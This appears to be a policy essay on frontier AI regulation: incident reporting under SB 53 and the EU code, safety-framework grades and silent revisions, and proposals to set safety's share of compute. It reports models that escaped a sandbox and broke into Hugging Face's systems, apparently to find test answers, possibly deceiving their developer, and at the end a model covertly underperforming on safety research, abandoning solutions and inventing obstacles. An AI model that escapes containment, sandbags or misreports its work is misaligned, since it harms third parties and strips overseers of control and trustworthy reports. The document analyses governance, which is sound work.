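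Developers and regulators can also fail to notice incidents. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts over two months on a wiki they used as a message board. Outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring or the EU's AI Office, found the posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws require incident reports to include little more than the date of the incident and a brief summary. They add that if this information stays inside a state agency with limited authority, reporting brings most of the burden and little of the benefit.

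They also describe how a reporting duty can reduce testing. If a company has to report only the risk assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum for these, the company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. SB 53's summaries of internal risks are open to this problem because the law requires a summary of "any assessment", as quoted by the state's Office of Emergency Services. The problem is more limited if a company commits to specific assessments in its framework.

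A reporting duty can still lower risk before anyone files a report, because a company that would have to explain a breach to the state has one more reason to prevent it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. It turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do, and confined the models to an environment with no direct internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

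This was the kind of test that the EU's code calls for. It showed that the models could hack, but it also caused the only known damage. A company with weaker models or a laxer testing program might have caused none.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier warnings and that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior behind the incident. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Nathan Calvin of Encode told the site that OpenAI seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite the warnings. If he is right, OpenAI failed at the second step, turning a finding into a decision.

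Outsiders can't settle this question. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report covers what the agents did in much more detail than what OpenAI did with its warnings.

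California concluded that SB 53 didn't require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The legal question was closer than his statement makes it sound. Because nobody was hurt, the answer depended on the law's rule about models that deceive their developer to get around controls.

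Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, depending on whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The exemption for tests meant to provoke deceit arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the incident caused no injuries and limited financial damage. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, so even if their laws had been in force, they probably wouldn't have covered this incident either.

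OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a European Commission official said on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. This seems to conflict with Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the break-in from a blog post, unless the Commission knew and Parliament didn't.

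It is uncertain whether EU law required OpenAI to report. The Next Web notes that Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The argument that Article 55 doesn't apply is weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release.

Afterward, OpenAI tightened the security of its test environment, which it said would slow its research, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI requested changes to SB 53 that would extend the law to models still in training or testing and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced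 an AI Kill Switch Act, which would revive a shutdown requirement like the one in SB 1047.

In the most encouraging case, OpenAI said in August that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune. The company set a threshold, found that a model had crossed it, and changed its plans, which is how a safety framework should work. But this happened within weeks of a public scandal, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do at a quieter time. A Business Insider journalist also noted that the company could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing work on them.

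Almost all of these changes followed from an accident that Hugging Face detected and stopped on its own, days before OpenAI connected the accident to its own test. A report to the state would have added little to them. A report in May, when OpenAI had only the warnings, might have mattered more, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to report warnings.

### Grading the frameworks

Accidents are a poor measure of ordinary compliance work, so several groups have graded what developers publish. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

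Low scores are unsurprising in a comparison with nuclear power, which has had decades to develop its practices. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance (who decides and who checks), where the best practices would have earned 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which requires little or no new science.

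The study scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. A company could score well with promises it ignores, or badly while doing excellent work that it never wrote down. The wording of many promises would also make it hard to check whether a company kept them. Frameworks often say that a company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, and even brief consideration would satisfy that promise.

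The same test result can also lead to different responses at different companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks vary in how often companies test, how much safety margin they leave below a threshold, and what they do when a model crosses it. Some companies commit to deleting the model's parameters, while others commit only to pausing development.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies' practices as well as their promises. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by June 3. The institute collected public documents and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

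| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

These grades don't measure risk. The overall grade also reflects watermarking, user privacy and military contracts, and a company with weak models can get an F while posing little catastrophic danger. The two right-hand columns are closer to what the compute-threshold laws regulate, but the experts grading them were still judging how good a company's practices looked from outside.

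SB 53 took effect between the winter and summer editions of the index, but the summer edition shows no visible jump in quality. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got worse. This isn't a fair test of the law, partly because the institute added indicators for military use and safety incidents, and partly because two of the four companies that declined are Chinese and SB 53 may not cover them.

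The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The laws may well have produced longer documents without fixing the stage where a finding is most likely to be overlooked.

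### Mistral's last place

Mistral is the index's only company based in the EU, which has the strictest of these laws. It has signed the EU's code in full but came last, with an overall score of 0.33 out of 4.3.

Some of this reflects the limited information available to the institute. It marked Mistral down for having no published safety framework, but the EU's code requires a company to send its framework to the AI Office, but not to publish it in full. Mistral also didn't answer the institute's survey. The timing also matters, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone until two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and Mistral has until August 2027 to bring its older models into compliance.

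The institute also criticized Mistral for reasons other than secrecy. It cited the company's weak results on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run themselves, and said Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral have all signed the code's safety chapter, yet their overall grades range from C+ to F. Differences between the companies therefore seem to have affected their grades far more than the rules they shared, at least before enforcement began.

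### Frameworks that change

People can hold a company to the commitments in its framework only if they notice when those commitments change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could be found and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, Zhu assessed whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

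Companies published an account of what they had changed for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They did not specifically identify 64 percent of these changes. They described about half of those only in general terms, for example by saying that they had made their safeguard requirements less prescriptive. They gave no indication of the rest, which made up 30 percent of all the changes.

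Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new commitments, which that figure leaves out. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, that share falls to about 48 percent. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

Some of the lost detail was numerical. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research originally gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The revised version refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". An outsider could in principle have measured a doubling, but it is hard to say what would count as a substantial acceleration over historical rates.

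SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification for any material change to its framework, but Zhu found no improvement in companies' accounts of their changes after the law took effect. The accounts omitted 60 percent of changes in the three revisions before that date and 67 percent in the five after it, though there were too few revisions for this difference to mean much. xAI published no account of a revision between December 2025 and June 2026 that contained 44 material changes. It is unclear how xAI met the duty to publish a justification, if the law applied.

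The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Different models' classifications often differed on whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, but they matched much better on whether a change was material and which way it went.

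Zhu's remedy would take little work. The law could require companies to list every material change to their frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens them, or to publish a marked-up copy. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but not of its largest, which dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Without such a record, an auditor in Illinois who checks a company against its current framework would accept every unnoticed weakening as the normal standard.

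### What outsiders can check

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a law under which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies are then meant to verify what the companies say, but more than a year after the law passed, that verification is still limited. The report says California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI and must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Companies' frameworks are central to the law, but the report treats how detailed they should be as a choice the state still has to make.

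The public can read a company's framework and transparency reports, but not its summaries of internal risks or its incident reports. Lawmakers and the governor can see the incident reports, though companies may be able to have trade secrets removed first, according to CalMatters (2025). Neither the public nor the state routinely sees the tests themselves.

Seven months after SB 53 took effect, the state had little evidence about compliance. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, without accusing any particular company.

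### Whether reporting takes staff from safety work

Critics say this paperwork does harm. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers and researchers, urged New York's legislature to reject the RAISE Act. It argued that a "reporting and compliance bureaucracy" would distract companies from finding and reducing risks, and would do little or nothing for security because the bill set no clear standard for good procedures. Rinehart objected to the same bill on similar grounds.

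Compliance work takes a larger share of a small safety team's time than of a large one's. Rinehart's highest estimate for the first year was 2,810 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If those hours came entirely from safety staff, they would take 1.5 percent of the time of a team of 100 and 15 percent of the time of a team of ten. To make up for the lost time, the larger team's remaining work would have to become about 1.5 percent more effective, and the smaller team's about 18 percent.

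Averages may understate the problem, because the person best able to explain a biological-weapons test to a regulator is probably the person who ran it, and few people can run such tests. Deadlines can also distort the work. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and others that tying reports to a model's release encourages companies to rush their assessments, and that reporting on a regular schedule would avoid this.

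Still, nobody has published figures showing that these laws have reduced safety research anywhere, and for the largest developers the compliance hours look too few to matter much. The complaint about vague standards is stronger, because a report that no one can judge takes as much work to write as a useful one. But that complaint supports more specific rules as much as it supports the AI Alliance's preference for no rules.

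Defenders of the laws expect the main benefits to come later. Singer and colleagues argue that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for better rules. This is plausible, but evidence about incidents will accumulate slowly if the definition of an incident excludes events like the break-in at Hugging Face.

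Outsiders have already begun scrutinizing developers' safety frameworks. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework over GPT-5.3-Codex only because the framework was public and OpenAI had disclosed the model's risk rating. Stelling and Zhu also needed the published texts. This scrutiny has not led to a penalty under SB 53, but it has made it much easier to see which promises are vague or have been weakened.

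One argument for turning companies' promises into legal duties is their record on voluntary ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined what 16 companies had publicly done about their pledges to the Biden administration. It credited 12 with advancing safety research, which most had reasons to do anyway, but only 5 with reporting safety evaluations. The study concluded that such commitments need clear definitions and public verification. SB 53 improves on voluntary pledges by making it illegal for a company to break a promise in its framework, but it leaves the definitions to the companies.

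### Other laws that make firms write their own plans

Legislators have used this approach for decades, mostly for factories. Researchers call it management-based regulation. Such a law makes a firm study its own risks and write a plan, without telling it which equipment to install or what result to achieve. Coglianese and Nash (2006) give the example of Section 112(r) of the US Clean Air Act, which concerns chemical accidents. The chemical industry runs a similar program, Responsible Care, in which managers assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan, train staff and explain the risks to people nearby.

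Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that this approach suits industries where firms differ a lot from one another and the government can't easily measure the result it wants. A single technical rule would fit few of these firms, and a performance target would be hard to enforce, but each firm knows its own operations.

Frontier AI meets both conditions, since developers build different systems and nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. The theory therefore supports the basic design of SB 53 and the EU's code. But a government that can't measure results also can't easily tell a good plan from a bad one.

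The best evidence that planning laws can work comes from pollution control. During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories that used toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce them. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes in toxic releases at about 31,000 factories, some in these states and some elsewhere. Factories with a planning duty cut their releases more than the others did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical.

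Bennear's finding is a reason to be less cynical about plans that firms write themselves, since compute-threshold laws also let companies decide what to do. But it may carry over to AI only in part. A factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it, so planning can reveal changes that pay for themselves. An AI developer may find some cheap improvements in the same way, such as removing access to a model's parameters from employees who don't need it. Expensive precautions, like delaying a release, don't save the company money, and a plan by itself gives it little reason to take them.

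The factories also had to report their releases, in pounds, to a federal inventory, whether or not their state required a plan. Researchers could therefore compare releases before and after a state's law took effect, and between states with and without one. AI has no comparable measure. A developer that cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent will probably see no catastrophe either way.

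Self-reported pollution figures can mislead, even when they measure something as concrete as pounds of chemicals. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also studied state pollution-prevention programs. Programs that made prevention cheaper significantly reduced reported releases. Programs that helped regulators monitor factories could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators could verify the numbers. California's annual incident reports will have the same problem. If the count doubles in 2028, developers may have become more careless or more honest, and it won't be possible to tell which from the reports alone.

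Other dangerous industries give the final judgment on safety to a regulator rather than the firm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how this works in nuclear power, rail and parts of the petrochemical industry. A company writes a safety case, a structured argument that its facility is safe enough, and a regulator must approve it before the company can build or operate the facility. The company still does most of the analysis, but it can lose the license if its argument is weak. Requiring approval therefore raises c, the formula's term for the chance that a bad finding changes a decision. None of the compute-threshold laws requires this approval, although the EU can restrict a model after its release.

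Zhu draws on research by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and by Nils Brunsson, about organizations whose formal rules have little to do with their daily work. They keep the rules because outsiders expect to see them. A developer that complied only for appearance would have an excellent framework but make its release decisions as if it had none.

Zhu tests the cosmetic explanation against a more innocent one. Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster showed how specialization can stop anyone in an organization from seeing all of its small departures from the rules. A company like that would leave many changes out of its accounts, but it would have no reason to omit weakenings more often than other changes. Frontier developers did omit weakenings more often in seven of the eight revisions with an account, which fits the cosmetic explanation better.

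That evidence shows how companies describe their promises, not what they do in the laboratory, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The people who write a list of changes may just be proudest of what they added. OpenAI's decision to hold back work on Astra shows that a framework can affect what a developer does. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing test results with the decisions that followed, and the investigators OpenAI let in after the break-in had agreed not to ask about that.

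## Proposals to set safety's share of compute by law

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice give developers much discretion over how they adjust their safety efforts for larger models. A compute-share mandate would instead require a developer to use at least a set fraction of its compute for safety research, or at most a set fraction for capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. No compute-threshold law contains such a rule, but researchers made detailed proposals for one in 2026.

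The amount of safety compute under such a rule is simple to calculate:

S = s × K

If the law requires a company to spend a fixed share of its compute on safety, a hundredfold rise in its total compute also raises its required safety compute a hundredfold, which is an elasticity of 1. At The Future Society's elasticity of 0.12 for compliance costs, the same rise would less than double those costs.

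The result depends on K covering everything the company runs, because final training runs use only a small share of research compute, as Denain and Wu found.

### Two early versions

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two earlier attempts to set a fixed share for safety. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

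OpenAI's pledge was much smaller than it sounded, because 20 percent of the compute "secured by then" is a fixed amount. If the company's compute tripled every year, as Epoch AI says its compute spending is doing, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 percent of the 2026 amount. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by calling for a third of the budget, an amount that grows as the budget does.

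The pledge was also in dispute within a year. OpenAI had announced it along with a new team, Superalignment, which it disbanded in May 2024 after the team's two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its 20 percent. OpenAI replied that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that the company was still keeping it. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right because OpenAI didn't publish how it divided its compute.

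### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The most complete plan for a mandate is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and mainly wants to slow it down. The plan came out a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

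Under the plan, a frontier company would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. A company with 100,000 chips could use up to 5,000 to develop better models and would have to use at least 25,000 for safety research.

The customer minimum lets companies keep earning money, but a company could abuse it by selling access to an outside firm, having that firm generate training data with the company's model, and buying the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices.

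Safety research is harder to police, because a regulator can't easily tell it from capability research. The plan would therefore make companies publish the results and nearly all of the code. A company that used its safety chips to find a faster way to train models would then pay the whole cost of a method its rivals could use for free. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

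If a company has to publish its code, it may keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, and the results might then not apply to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask an outside auditor for further exceptions, but the auditor would have to make sure that any capability progress was made public.

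Because these rules might not work, the project proposes starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The minimum would rise to 25 percent once the research seemed to be improving safety without advancing capabilities much.

A 25 percent minimum would be a large increase for Anthropic. In July, the company estimated that safety used 6 percent of its research compute. If research uses roughly three quarters of all its compute, safety's share of the total is between 4 and 5 percent. The minimum would have taken about $2.5 billion of the company's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026.

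### A share that rises with capability

The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure what each company's best models can do, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum percentages in response. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

Suppose the safety minimum rises from 5 to 25 percent as a company's models improve, and its total compute grows tenfold over the same period. Its safety compute then grows fiftyfold:

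ε = log(50) / log(10) ≈ 1.7

With an elasticity above 1, safety effort grows faster than the company's compute. It also responds to capability gains from better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses.

One reason to raise the minimums over time is that, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, a constant percentage causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak. The project would prefer the delay to come later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems could help with the safety research.

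A company that wants to avoid a higher minimum has a reason to make its models look weak. The project expects auditors to catch this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

### Verified disclosure and a 15 percent cap

By November 2026 the project's researchers were putting disclosure first. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that companies should regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors should check the reports. In his view, nearly any plan to slow AI development needs this, because a company can always use unmonitored chips to break the rules. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a ban on using a new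 model for research.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours, the person or account responsible, and the model or data involved.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
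3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capability category, which it picks at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample would make large-scale cheating risky. If a tenth of the compute outside the capability category actually went to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2 percent did, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognize the sampled project as capability work.

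Once companies can make credible disclosures, they or the government can limit capability research. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with two example disclosures that use made-up numbers.

| Use of compute | Example without a limit | Example with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds back into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
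| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This proposal caps capability research but sets no minimum for safety. In the example, capability research's share of compute falls by 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to serving customers and only 7 to other research. A company could comply with a cap by selling far more of its existing models' output, without doing any extra safety research.

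In their blog version, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.) They call the estimate rough, and they don't think a year would be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

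A cap has an advantage over rules that only delay large training runs, because limiting the compute for experiments also slows the discovery of better methods. If researchers keep finding such methods while a company waits to train, the improvements accumulate and the next run can produce a sudden jump. Lifland calls this a software overhang.

### Amodei's principles

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a different approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

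None of the five sets a share of compute for safety. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check whether a company's safety practices worked as described. The government could block both releases and internal training runs. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait.

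Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that in September Amodei considered two methods for the last element. One was to limit the compute for capability research. The other was to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. He now favors the second because it rewards companies for making models safer, while a compute limit only slows them down.

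That is a good argument if somebody can tell when a model is safe enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, replies for the AI Futures Project that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Because the pressure to continue is so strong, auditors might approve weak cases and so legitimize dangerous work. Blocking individual models also doesn't prevent the theft of discoveries made before the company has built a dangerous model. In August, the project had called limits on assessed risk its best guess at the ideal system, though it warned that they would take longer to prepare.

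Anthropic has started with its own 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. The company also postponed the main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time such measures would buy:

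| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days |

The last figure covers the arrival of dangerous capabilities more generally, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. All three figures, and the year's delay from a 15 percent cap, come from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model. If the model is roughly right, the cap would cause a far longer delay than any of these waits and cost companies far more.

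Parekh reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. This raises safety's share of the workforce without any rule about compute.

### Who should give up the compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked whether extra compute for safety should be taken from the compute that serves customers or from capability research.

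The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. The period lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months. At the start, a single company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers.

The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Some of it builds up with every month that a model is in use, and some comes with every step to a more capable one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, Z, which reduces all later danger:

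danger = unprotected danger × e^(−Z)

monthly increase in Z = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05))

Here s is safety's share of compute. At the starting share, half of the learning comes from work that uses no dedicated compute, such as a company studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of s.

If safety gets 5 percent of compute, safety knowledge (Z) reaches about 1.55 after 18 months, and the danger is about 21 percent of what it would be with no safety knowledge. If safety gets 14.8 percent, Z reaches 2.11 and the danger is about 12 percent of what it would be with no safety knowledge. Nearly tripling safety's share speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

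Learning in this model depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. If a company's total compute doubles every six months and safety's share stays at 5 percent, its safety compute also doubles, but the company learns no faster than before. If Gan is right, an elasticity of 1 only keeps safety research from slowing down.

Gan then supposes that a regulator lets customers lose about two months' worth of normal services during the takeoff period. If customers give up the compute at a constant rate, that frees enough for the 14.8 percent share, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the company does most of the safety work early, the probability falls to 51 percent. In that case, more than a third of its compute goes to safety at first, and the share is back to 5 percent when capability is halfway to its endpoint.

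These numbers depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 percent starting risk comes from an example in the AI Futures Project's plan, and Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut that risk to 40 percent. The early-spending policy cuts a starting risk of 25 percent to 14 percent, and a starting risk of 5 percent to 2.6 percent. It removes about half of the cumulative danger in each case, so the final risk depends mostly on the assumed starting risk.

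Whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research depends less on the starting risk. Taking it from customers doesn't delay capabilities, but each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research would free once it was finished.

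In Gan's baseline, the better source of compute for extra safety work depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use. If customers would end up with more than about 64 percent of all compute, the extra safety compute should come from their current share. Below that level, some should also come from capability research.

Where the extra safety compute should come from also depends on how much compute capability research already uses, since taking one percentage point from a large share causes less delay. Once that share passes about 64 percent, the extra compute should come from capability research, no matter how much customers could use. According to Anthropic's prospectus, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that, at least on those accounts, the extra safety compute should come from capability research.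 But the remaining 73 percent includes free users and some safety work, so the true research share could be above or below 64 percent. Gan's answer also changes if customers value extra service differently.

This broadly supports the AI Futures Project's decision to take compute from capability research, but Gan and the project disagree on timing. The project would start with a low safety minimum and raise it, partly because the rules need testing, and wants most of the slowdown to come late. Gan's best policies schedule safety work early, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, and they mostly cut capability research early too.

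The disagreement depends on how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves. Gan's baseline assumes no improvement. Under the model's other assumptions, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the takeoff period before safety compute could rise relative to customers' compute. The AI Futures Project expects smarter AI systems to help a great deal, and its order may well be right if they make safety research ten times as productive.

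### Relabelling

A company can meet a safety minimum by relabeling existing work as safety work. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also "fairly easy to game".

Suppose a company builds 1,000 programming tasks to check whether an AI agent cheats. It then trains its next model on them, and the model becomes both more honest and better at programming. The company could describe the whole project as safety research. If it did this often enough, it could raise its reported safety share of compute from 6 percent to 25 percent without changing any experiments.

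The AI Futures Project relies on publication to remove the motive. Dean and Larsen instead use a strict definition, under which any work that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that there are many borderline cases, but their priority is to prevent companies from making large capability gains through work that isn't counted as capability research.

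The strict definition closes the loophole but discourages some valuable work. If an auditor decided that some of Anthropic's interpretability research improved the company's models, that research would compete with ordinary capability work for room under the 15 percent cap. The company might then drop safety research that is also useful in its products.

Even honest safety research advances capabilities somewhat. The AI Futures Project assumed in its projections that a 25 percent safety minimum would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute for capability research. Under the plan, that would double the effective compute for capability research from 5 to 10 percent. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so doubling the compute makes research about 41 percent faster.

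Gan tested the effect of making a regulator commit to fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. In the cases where safety work didn't advance capabilities, being wrong about its productivity raised the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points. Where it did, committing early could raise that probability by about 6 points in one of the main cases, because safety work caused less delay than the regulator expected and a better-informed regulator could have demanded more of it. Finding out how much safety work advances capabilities is therefore more useful than estimating its productivity precisely. The model assumes that the regulator can see what each chip is used for, so it leaves out deliberate relabelling.

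### What auditors can see

Companies don't yet keep the records an auditor would need. Gan points out that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool rather than by task, and that its 6 percent estimate relied on best-effort labels.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. A company could run capability work on unrecorded chips or have another firm do it. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat.

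If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 15 percent for capability research could be using 21 percent. At Gan's square-root rate, its research would go about 18 percent faster than it would at the 15 percent cap. That error is tolerable for a cap meant to cut capability research from 66 percent, but it would make a 5 percent safety minimum impossible to check, because the error is larger than the minimum.

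The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access to a company, interviews, and whistleblower protections would be enough for a domestic rule. It also suggests AI auditors, because the company can delete their memories afterward. Dean and Larsen add that executives would probably check a public disclosure much more carefully themselves if they had to sign it.

### Compute spent and work done

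For a mandate to work, safety researchers also need enough useful work to do with the compute. If a 25 percent minimum took effect immediately, the few hundred people in Olson's rough headcount would have to find good uses for billions of dollars' worth of chips every quarter. Some would probably rerun experiments at a larger scale when they already had the answer.

The AI Futures Project replies in part that some safety work needs a lot of compute, including the constant monitoring of AI agents, and it would raise the minimum gradually. Companies could also give compute to outside researchers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models.

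AI systems could do more of the safety research themselves, but they may not do it properly. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published on November 4, 2026, describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra received matched programming tasks described as either safety research or capability research. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items under the capability description and about 10 percent under the safety description. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

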